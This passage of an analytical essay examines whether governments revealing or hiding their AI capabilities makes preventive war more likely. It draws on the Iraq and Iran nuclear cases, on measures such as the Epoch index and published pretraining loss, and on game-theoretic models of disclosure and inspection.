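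Israel justified its attack on Iran by claiming that intelligence showed Iran had reached a "point of no return". The Economist examined that claim in *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*. Lillis and Cohen (2025) reported in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* that American intelligence had concluded Iran was not actively pursuing a weapon and was up to three years from being able to produce one and deliver it to a target. An American official told them that Iran was about as close as a state could get without building a weapon. The general in charge of American forces in the region testified that Iran could make enough weapons-grade material for a simple bomb in a week, CBS News reported.

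These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because producing material for a bomb might take a week while building a deliverable weapon might take three years. Neither estimate covers whether Iran's leaders would decide to build one. Although the two allies had largely the same intelligence, they reached different conclusions, which *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to military doctrine, tolerance for risk and prior assumptions. President Trump rejected the finding that Iran was not building a weapon, telling reporters "I don't care what she said" about his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard (Michigan Public, 2025).

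The United States joined the strikes, which lasted until 24 June. They badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation. An early American assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, according to The Times of Israel (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that by 2 July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission had said "many years". Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to the uranium.

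Iran then refused to disclose where the uranium was. On 27 February 2026, with American forces massed in the region, the agency issued a report that again pressed for access. Washington could use the report to argue that Iran was hiding something, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. The United States and Israel attacked the next day and killed Iran's supreme leader. In written testimony in March, quoted by Asianet Newsable, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous June. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including the nuclear programme, regime change and Iran's killing of protesters, so it is hard to judge how much openness would have helped.

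The fighting has left Iran with less reason to be open. The two sides signed an interim deal in June 2026 but disagreed within days about when inspectors would return, according to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. The ceasefire collapsed in July. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, a largely symbolic step because China and Russia can veto sanctions (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

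By 13 November inspectors still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and wanted assurance that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Secrecy makes the agency more suspicious, but a state that expects more bombing has reason to fear that an inventory of its sites would be used to choose targets.

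### Where the cases differ

China and Iran were both visibly growing stronger, but only Iran was attacked, so visible growth is not enough to cause a preventive attack. Accurate inspection is not enough to prevent one either, since inspectors had been inside Iran's Fordow enrichment plant three days before the war began. Iraq was not growing stronger, but the United States attacked it over a weapons programme that it only suspected. Gilpatric revealed that the United States was strong and still growing stronger, and the Soviet Union responded by trying to catch up.

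How much an attacker expected to lose better distinguishes the cases that ended in an attack from those that didn't. A Soviet attack on the United States would have been suicidal, and an American attack on China might have led to a long war. Iraq had endured a decade of sanctions, and American planners expected to win quickly. Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah before June 2025. This fits both Fearon's view that nuclear weapons prevent such attacks and Mueller's worry about attacks in which the attacker expects to lose little.

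But attackers misjudged the consequences of war. The occupation of Iraq lasted more than eight years. The strikes on Iran in 2025 ended within two weeks, but in the war that began in 2026 Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz and caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. A government deciding whether to reveal a growing lead has to consider what consequences its rival expects if it attacks, which may be much less severe than the real ones.

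None of the three suspected states managed to reassure its rivals. China hardly tried, Iraq had destroyed its evidence, and Iran could show inspectors its uranium but not what its leaders would decide to do with it. Reassurance came closest to succeeding between 2016 and 2018, when Iran accepted limits and inspections and nobody bombed its nuclear sites. The United States abandoned that arrangement even though inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied with it. Like Iran, a state that proved the power of its newest AI model would still have to convince its rivals of its intentions.

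### Why these cases cannot give rates

The two wars in these four cases are not a reliable guide to how often such situations lead to war. Gartzke's objection to case studies applies here, since these four are famous because they ended in war or came close to it. By contrast, few people outside the field have heard of the 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

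Suppose 100 governments reveal their strength and 100 hide it, and rivals attack four of the first group and eight of the second. All 12 attacks become famous, along with two peaceful cases from each group. Someone who studied only the famous cases would find that rivals attacked four of the six governments that revealed their strength (67 percent) and eight of the ten that hid it (80 percent). The true rates are 4 and 8 percent. Hiding strength doubles the risk of attack in this example, but in the famous cases it appears to raise the risk by only about a fifth.

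The four cases also differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of disclosure. They span 65 years and involve different weapons, leaders and alliances. They are not independent either, because governments learn from earlier cases. American officials who judged Iran in 2025 remembered that their predecessors had been wrong about Iraq, and Iran's leaders had seen what happened to Saddam Hussein after he disarmed.

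## How well rivals can judge each other's AI

A government can estimate how many AI chips a rival has and test the models its companies release, much as American satellites could photograph Soviet missiles in 1961 and inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium in 2025. The government learns much less about unreleased models or how fast the next ones will improve.

### What outsiders can see

Released models are the easiest part of a rival's AI to judge, because anyone with an account, including a foreign intelligence agency, can test them. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a rival can download the model and study it on its own computers. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research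 are getting harder to measure.

A public score in one field gives a rough idea of a model's ability in others. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the group that reaches one threshold first will probably reach many others first. A rival could therefore use public scores to guess at abilities that have no published scores, such as military planning. This would not work for what they call "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a narrow field such as cybersecurity.

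Data centres are large enough to see in satellite images, so a rival can estimate how much computing power a country has. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million AI chips in early 2026. They suggest also tracking how much model output of a given quality a country can produce, and how long its government would need to redirect computing power in an emergency. Satellite images cannot show how quickly a country could use its chips in a crisis. A country whose chips belong to many private companies might be slower than a rival with fewer chips and closer links between industry and the armed forces.

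Rivals can see part of what is spent on AI. Private investment in American AI passed $100 billion in 2024, but companies do not usually report what they spend on developing AI separately from what they spend on running it for customers. A rival that sees a budget double therefore cannot tell whether the money is going toward a better model or toward serving more users. Rivals can also see which companies hire well-known researchers, but usually not what those researchers work on.

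Methods and training data are mostly hidden, and they can matter as much as chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips could do the work of about 44 times as many. A developer that kept similar improvements secret could pull far ahead of a rival with equally large data centres.

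A rival also needs to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, because this affects whether a lead will grow. Companies have begun to publish some evidence of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

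Military uses of AI are harder to see. Some Chinese officers discuss their difficulties in journals, but governments keep the performance of particular systems secret. Major scientific projects used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave rivals some warning. Pruet and colleagues fear that AI could make important discoveries inside a small data centre, where outsiders would find them almost impossible to detect.

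### The public gap between American and Chinese models

Independent testers combine many test results into a single score, which lets them compare models from different companies. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and seven months later its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. The best score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a model that scores 7.5 points below the best one is about six months behind.

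The scores are not precise enough to measure small gaps. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, a score of 156.2, with an uncertainty range of 153.7 to 159.7, which covers almost five months of progress. Wildeford and Delaney thought American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart, and a gap of that size could be largely measurement error.

The best models with published weights are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. Whether that gap is growing matters even more for the risk of preventive attack than its size. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that the best score among open-weight reasoning models rises by 13.3 points a year (range 11.6 to 14.9), and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the best models of any kind. If both figures are right, the gap widens by 3.3 points a year, or between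 two and three months of progress. But scores from August 2025 to March 2026 suggest that the best models improve by about 15 points a year, barely above Ivanov's range for open-weight models. Two analysts using the same public index could therefore disagree about whether China is falling further behind.

Washington can also examine China's best open-weight models more closely than Beijing can examine America's best models. Ivanov could download 19 open-weight models and measure them directly. But the leading American companies keep their best weights private, so a Chinese tester can only send questions to those models and study the answers.

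### When laboratories hold models back

Public scores cover only the models that companies have released. The real gap in months is the public gap, plus the time the leader holds back a finished model, minus the time the follower does. Suppose Chinese models appear to be six months behind. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is nine months. If the delays are one month and five months, it is two. Neither government can be sure how long the other country's companies hold their models back.

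A government that knows about most of a rival's AI models can still misjudge the rival's progress if it doesn't know about the best one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1 point above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, which had been improving by 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 5.8 points above the same trend, which put it about five months ahead. A government that knew about Opus 4.7 but not Mythos Preview would have seen no sign that Anthropic was improving faster than before.

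METR has seen internal data from Anthropic and published a graph that appears to include unreleased models, though Anthropic let it share very little of the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum, compares two of these models with public ones from the same dates and finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's recent pace of 29 points a year. If the post identifies the models correctly, the hidden part of Anthropic's lead was small on those dates.

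If progress speeds up, a leader's advantage in capability could grow even while it stays the same number of months ahead. A six-month lead equals 7 points if scores rise by 14 points a year, and 14.5 points if they rise by 29.

### What OpenAI published

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, information that AI companies had rarely shared (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and to pass each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

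Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In later training, especially reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training.

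Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)/N

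Here p1 to pN are the probabilities that the model assigned to the N tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it 47 percent would have a loss of 0.76.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

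### What a rival could infer about growth

Two days later METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A rival's estimate of how long it has depends heavily on which trend line it uses. From a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would need almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. METR is unsure of the exact rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss fell between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend. At those rates, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in three to eight months.

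A rival might also doubt that the acceleration will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, and the fall should slow. METR could not rule this out with figures for 13 models from one company.

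nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that its author has kept adding to, gives another reason for caution about trends. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The second speed-up may have had the same cause as the first and simply come later, although many people attribute it to AI's help with AI research. A foreign government that followed only the leading company at each moment could mistake two single speed-ups for a pace that keeps increasing.

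The broader indexes of capability also show no sudden change in early 2026. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers. Models differ in how well they use extra output, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes, so it could have caused the rapid rise in scores before 2026, even if the rise afterwards had a different cause.

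These doubts affect how a rival should respond. In the two-day example, the rival attacked if it put the probability that the lead was growing above 0.6. Suppose it starts at 0.4 and then sees a record like OpenAI's. If it thinks a growing lead is twice as likely as a stable one to produce such a record, its estimate rises to 0.57, and a generous offer can still keep the peace. If it thinks a growing lead is three times as likely, its estimate rises to 0.67, and no offer is enough. So whether publication is safe could depend on whether the rival's analysts agree with METR or with gw.

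### What the loss leaves out

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and explained why he thought loss was a poor basis for limits. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss appears to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier decline was steadier. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but can't tell from them which company has the better model.

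Kaplan's main objection is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, a difference of roughly a year of progress. The loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137, well below o3's 149.

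A rival that could see only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that the company had stalled in the years before 2026, when its models were improving quickly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In 2026 the same rival might wrongly conclude that progress had sped up, since the loss began to fall faster while the indexes kept their earlier pace.

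The loss is more informative when combined with a release date. Using both, Ivanov could predict the Epoch scores of open-weight reasoning models quite accurately. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the total rate of improvement, so two such models with the same loss but released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points. If this held for American companies' private models, a rival could estimate their scores from a published loss, but it would also need to put that loss on a common scale. Ivanov did this by measuring every model on the same texts, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models.

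Others have questioned whether OpenAI's figures are accurate. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it, and that newer models might predict code better because developers train them on more code. Mowshowitz doubted that the curve was misleading, but noted that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and had changed how its models divide text into tokens. Ivanov found that open-weight models ranked much the same on code as on ordinary web text.

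Kaplan also warns that a company could change its model's loss through choices about training or the format of the test. Making a model look worse is especially easy. Ivanov notes that a model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have an infinite loss but might still be extremely capable. A developer could fool a rival more subtly by shifting 14 percent of the probability in every prediction to a meaningless symbol. This would raise a loss of 0.76 to 0.91, the same as GPT-4's, and the developer could later remove the symbol to recover the original model.

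A developer could make a model look better by training it on the test text, though this takes more effort. A foreign government would find such training hard to detect because the text is the company's private code.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A company's statements about its AI reach investors, customers and foreign governments at the same time. The company has a reason to exaggerate because investors may pay more for its shares if it seems close to a breakthrough. Its government also has a reason to exaggerate, because it may hope that a rival will make concessions to a country whose companies seem close to one.

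Governments and companies also have reasons to seem weaker than they are. A government that fears sabotage may not want a rival to know how advanced its AI is, as Arnold pointed out, and a company with an exceptional model has to worry that spies will try to steal it. A Chinese company that admitted it had nearly caught up might prompt Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports, but it might also boast of its progress to convince Washington that the controls had failed. An American analyst reading the boast would need to know which response the company expected before correcting for its motives.

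When some developers exaggerate their progress and others hide it, a claim of success can be evidence against success. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a company has automated most of its AI research. If the company would announce this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, an announcement should raise the rival's estimate to 60 percent. Suppose the government then urges successful companies to keep quiet, so that only 40 percent of them announce it, while the rate of false announcements stays at 60 percent. An announcement should now lower the estimate to 40 percent, and silence should raise it to 60 percent.

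Pruet and colleagues quote Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who suggested that the country to watch might be one that goes quiet while it uses AI to build something like fusion power. But companies may also say little because they have nothing impressive to report.

Information that embarrasses its source is easier to believe. OpenAI's record showed that its pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years, which a company trying to impress investors would rather not admit. But that flat period also makes the progress of 2026 look more dramatic. Kaplan's company had a less striking curve, which may have given him a motive to criticize the measure, but the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is a sound reason to distrust it either way.

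### What espionage changes

A spy inside a leading AI company could report on unreleased models, secret methods and how much of the company's research is already done by AI. Such spying can make war less likely even if the rival never discovers it, because a government that knows its rival's strength can avoid offering too little in negotiations. But a report that the rival's lead was growing could prompt an attack.

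Stealing a model can also narrow the gap between rivals. Suppose China is publicly six months behind and secretly copies the best American model. Chinese leaders now know more about American AI, and they know they have closed most of the gap in models, though they may still have fewer chips to run them on. If they don't release the copy, American leaders will still believe they are six months ahead, and this mistake could lead them to offer too little in a crisis.

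AI may also make it harder to keep secrets. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in open research. A capable AI might rediscover such an idea without anyone stealing it. A country whose lead depended on secret training methods could lose that lead this way without seeing any sign of theft.

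Pruet and colleagues think AI might even reconstruct roughly what ministers said in a closed meeting, using what outsiders already know about how those ministers behave. That would address leaders' intentions, which inspectors could not determine in Iran. But a government relying on the reconstruction would have no recording or witness to check it against, and its rival could not correct a mistake without being suspected of lying.

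## When disclosure is believed and what it costs

A government that wants a rival to judge its AI correctly can offer proof instead of relying on the rival's spies and analysts to get it right. This works only if the rival has good reason to believe the proof and the government gains more by convincing the rival than it loses by revealing the information.

### What makes proof convincing

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate troops besieged a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Its commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender and repelled an attack. A Confederate army of about 24,000 then arrived and announced that it had surrounded him. Wilder had heard such claims before, so he asked to see for himself. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines while he counted the guns, and he surrendered without another battle. Lindsey uses the episode to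 show that a strong side can sometimes prove its strength while giving up almost nothing. Wilder could check the evidence himself, and the Confederates risked little by showing him because a surrounded garrison could hardly use what it learned.

A witness who has no reason to help the side offering proof can also convince a rival. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet the defeated officers of a French relief force, whose word he had good reason to trust. International inspectors could vouch for a state's AI in a similar way, but only for the systems they examined, and only if the rival thought them competent and independent.

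Proof is also convincing if a weaker state would lose more by faking it than it could gain. A high score on a published test is poor proof, since a developer can train a model on the test. A model that solves new problems the rival's scientists chose that morning is better proof, although the scientists would still have to make sure no human experts were helping it.

An impressive display may prove little about capability. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked invincible, while American ships with better technology kept their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive.

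### Why silence can give a state away

If a state can easily prove its strength and everyone knows this, others may infer how strong it is even when it says nothing. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the argument to work from the early 1980s.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and B can prove the true figure without reducing its payoff. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The two sides split the gain from avoiding war equally, so B receives a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If B stayed silent whatever its chance, it would receive the average, 0.4, so it would do better to prove a chance of 0.5 or 0.6. A would then infer that a silent B had a chance of 0.4 or less and would give it only 0.3, the average of the remaining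 figures. B would then also prove a chance of 0.4, which would lower the share for silence to 0.25. At that point B would prove a chance of 0.3 too, so A could be sure that a silent B had a chance of 0.2.

When a state stays silent, its rival assumes it is hiding whatever it would least like to admit. A state that wants better terms would gladly prove its strength, so its silence suggests weakness. In the two-day example, silence instead suggested a growing lead. A government that said nothing about its AI could therefore seem weak now but about to become strong, the combination most likely to tempt a rival to attack.

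### When silence stays ambiguous

Unravelling fails if A does not know whether B could prove its strength. In the original example, A offers B 0.5 if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to be strong, and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose A thinks B is 70 percent likely to be strong, so it offers 0.5 and there is no war. Then an inspection scheme opens, but half of strong states cannot use it because their best AI runs on systems too secret to show. If the other half use it, the probability that a silent B is strong falls to 54 percent. A therefore offers a silent B only 0.2, and a strong B that could not prove its strength fights. The scheme raises the chance of war from zero to 35 percent.

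If only a third of strong states could use the scheme, A would still offer a silent B 0.5. If all of them could, A would know whether B was strong. Neither case leads to war, so the danger comes from a scheme that covers many systems but leaves out some important ones.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) uses a general model to show a related result, that in some equilibria a party with hard evidence can end up worse off than if it had none. In that model, as in this example, the party that learns the truth uses it to give the other as little as possible. B's average payoff in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.41 when the scheme opens.

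Silence also stays ambiguous if a state must give up a lot to prove its strength. In the example with five possible strengths, if B must give up 0.06 to prove its strength, it stays silent when its chance of winning is 0.2 or 0.3. If B must give up 0.12, it also stays silent when its chance is 0.4. For military AI, most of this loss would probably come from what the rival learned during the inspection, not from the inspection itself.

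### What a rival can do with the proof

Lindsey argues that strong and weak states alike may hide their strength, even if they could prove it for nothing, because an uninformed enemy is more likely to choose the wrong plan. In 1943 the Allies had no good alternative to invading Sicily, but they persuaded the Germans that a large army was about to attack Greece. The army did not exist, but the Germans moved forces away from Sicily to meet it. A state may choose to fight a rival that overestimates it, because the rival will waste forces guarding against attacks the state cannot make. The Allies were already at war, so the case shows how valuable a secret can be in battle, but it is not evidence that keeping one has caused a war.

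Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. The Soviets found countermeasures after a spy ring told them, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their lost tracking ability.

Much of the earlier research held that states have little reason to reveal clandestine military capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) argues that revealing them can benefit a state during a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability the easier it is to replace and the harder it is for a rival to counter.

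In the example of A and B, suppose military AI adds 0.3 to a strong B's chance of winning, and the two sides would split equally what peace saves. B can get 0.5 by fighting, or 0.6 by proving its strength if A learns nothing useful from the proof. If the proof lets A cancel half of the AI's advantage, B's share falls to 0.45, and B does better to hide its strength and fight. If B has a substitute that restores half of what it lost, its share rises to 0.525, and disclosure is again better than fighting.

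Green and Long's 2017 article describes one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have repaired the flaws it relied on fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying. This ability was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

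The main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal* is a long case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare. The case fits the theory, but it covers only one competition between two states, and historians have better records of capabilities that governments revealed than of those they kept secret.

By this reasoning, governments should hide a specific flaw they have found in a rival's network, because the rival could repair it. They should also hide training methods, which a rival could copy quickly. They can more safely reveal how much computing power they have, because a rival can see much of it anyway and would need years to match it. If an AI found new flaws every week, each one would be less valuable, so its owner could reveal one to prove what the AI can do. A government that feared accidental nuclear war might even point out a flaw in a rival's nuclear command system so that the rival would repair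 it.

Third countries may also copy what a state reveals to its rival. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risk that revealing secret capabilities helps technology spread. For example, an American demonstration meant for Beijing could show a third country which approach to AI is worth pursuing.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Governments can sometimes show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This does not prove that the deception prevented one, since countering stealth may just have been hard. Much of the story also comes from a man who helped run the operation.

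Holmes likewise recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding technical details. An AI developer could let a rival's experts set tasks for a sealed model and see only the answers. The experts would learn what the model could do but not how its developer had trained it. They could still use the answers to help train their own model, so the developer would have to limit how many they received.

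Total secrecy also weakens the state that keeps the secret. Holmes points out that forces perform poorly with a weapon they have never practised using in realistic conditions. Green and Long report that organisers of even classified American war games may include secret capabilities without telling participants what those capabilities do. One participant called them "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about their own side's AI will struggle to plan with it, and cannot tell their leaders how much more the country should demand because of it.

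### Why states may prefer to keep rivals guessing

So far, B has had its secret from the start. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008), two states begin with no secrets and create them by deciding how much to arm. The paper finds that in a large class of models, states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their strength even though this risks war.

Suppose B can secretly spend 0.1 on military AI that raises its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. If A were sure that B had bought the AI, it would offer 0.5, and B could save the money and still take the 0.5. If A were sure that B had not, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to buy the AI and fight, for a net 0.4. B's choice therefore cannot be predictable. In equilibrium, B buys the AI 60 percent of the time and A offers 0.5 two-thirds of the time, so the chance of war is 20 percent.

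If A could see B's choice, B would always buy the AI, A would always offer 0.5, and there would be no war. B would average 0.4 and A would average 0.5, the same as under secrecy, because B's extra spending on arms would equal what peace saved. Openness would prevent war deaths, but in this example a government that counted only its own average payoff would have no reason to propose it.

Lindsey notes that states in Meirowitz and Sartori's model also remain at peace if they can reveal their strength perfectly. This result gives governments a reason to agree to inspections before they arm. It also explains why each might later regret the agreement if inspections exposed its plans as well.

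### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Inspectors have to find a state's military AI before they can measure it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that finding it is unusually hard because civilian and military AI look alike and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield after small changes, and AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours.

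Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it occupies a few specialised sites, and an inspector who visits them learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. To verify a limit on AI, inspectors might have to examine algorithms, training data and the way armed forces use them, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much.

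They think governments could make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Military AI could similarly run on separate hardware and networks, carry a digital watermark, and record its reasoning in a form inspectors could audit.

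Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set these standards and to supply military AI only to countries that adopt them. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

Although a watermark can prove that a system is military, a missing one cannot prove that a system is civilian, because a state could cheat by running unmarked military AI in an ordinary data centre. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel would work only if a secret advantage would be small and short-lived, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel is therefore least likely to hold when the commitment problem is worst. Separate military hardware would also let an attacker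 identify which buildings to strike, and might make an attack more tempting by reducing the harm to civilians.

### Mueller's three strategies

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme into three strategies. A state can "protect and preempt", which includes concealing, hardening and duplicating its facilities, and perhaps disabling an attacker's weapons first. It can "threaten and respond", so that an attacker expects painful retaliation. Or it can "reassure and reward", for example through openness or shared technology, so that its rival prefers the status quo.

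A rival that learns more about an AI programme may fear it less, but can also attack it more effectively. Suppose a rival values stopping the programme at 0.4, would lose 0.1 by attacking, and has a 20 percent chance of success. Its average gain from attacking is 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 it would lose, so it does not attack. The state running the programme then admits inspectors, who find it less threatening than expected, and the rival now values stopping it at only 0.2. But the inspectors also learn which power and cooling equipment the data centres cannot run without, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 60 percent. The average gain is now 0.12, so the rival attacks even though it fears the programme less. If the inspectors had learned only enough to raise the chance to 40 percent, the rival would not have attacked.

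Threats can make openness safer, though they do less against covert sabotage. If retaliation raised the rival's expected cost from 0.1 to 0.15, the rival would not attack even after the inspection. Mueller recommends measures that support one strategy without undermining the others. Spare capacity makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone, and better methods of tracing cyberattacks make retaliation more credible.

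He also expects reassurance to work slowly. Foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and they trust actions over words. One open day at a data centre would probably do little to change how Beijing and Washington see each other.

### Choosing what to show, to whom and when

A government can disclose how capable its AI is today or how fast it is improving. Disclosing today's level corrects a rival that underestimates the state's current strength, which makes that rival less likely to make a low offer. But repeated disclosures of the level also reveal growth. Disclosing growth calms a rival that had overestimated it and alarms one that had underestimated it. A company's record of its pretraining loss mostly reveals growth. To reveal less about growth, a government could prove only that its AI can do a particular task, without giving a score, and do so at irregular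 intervals.

Private disclosure suits a government that has more than one rival. Saddam Hussein, who did not want Iran to know how weak Iraq was, might have found it easier to prove Iraq's weakness to Washington alone. A leader who learns in private that a rival is strong can also back down without public humiliation. But private proof may leak, and it may alarm allies who suspect a secret deal. Public proof corrects the mistakes of many governments at once and helps a rival's leaders explain to their own citizens why they are making concessions. But public proof also gives every other state a chance to copy what it sees.

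One-sided disclosure needs no agreement, so a government can use it quickly in a crisis. But it corrects only the rival's mistakes, and the disclosing government learns nothing in return. In a simultaneous exchange, both sides learn, and neither has to go first. But they may struggle to agree on what counts as an equal exchange, because a state with secret training methods has more to lose from showing its code than one that relies on a very large number of chips. An exchange could also show both governments that the gap between them is wider than either had thought, which might increase the weaker one's fear of falling further behind.

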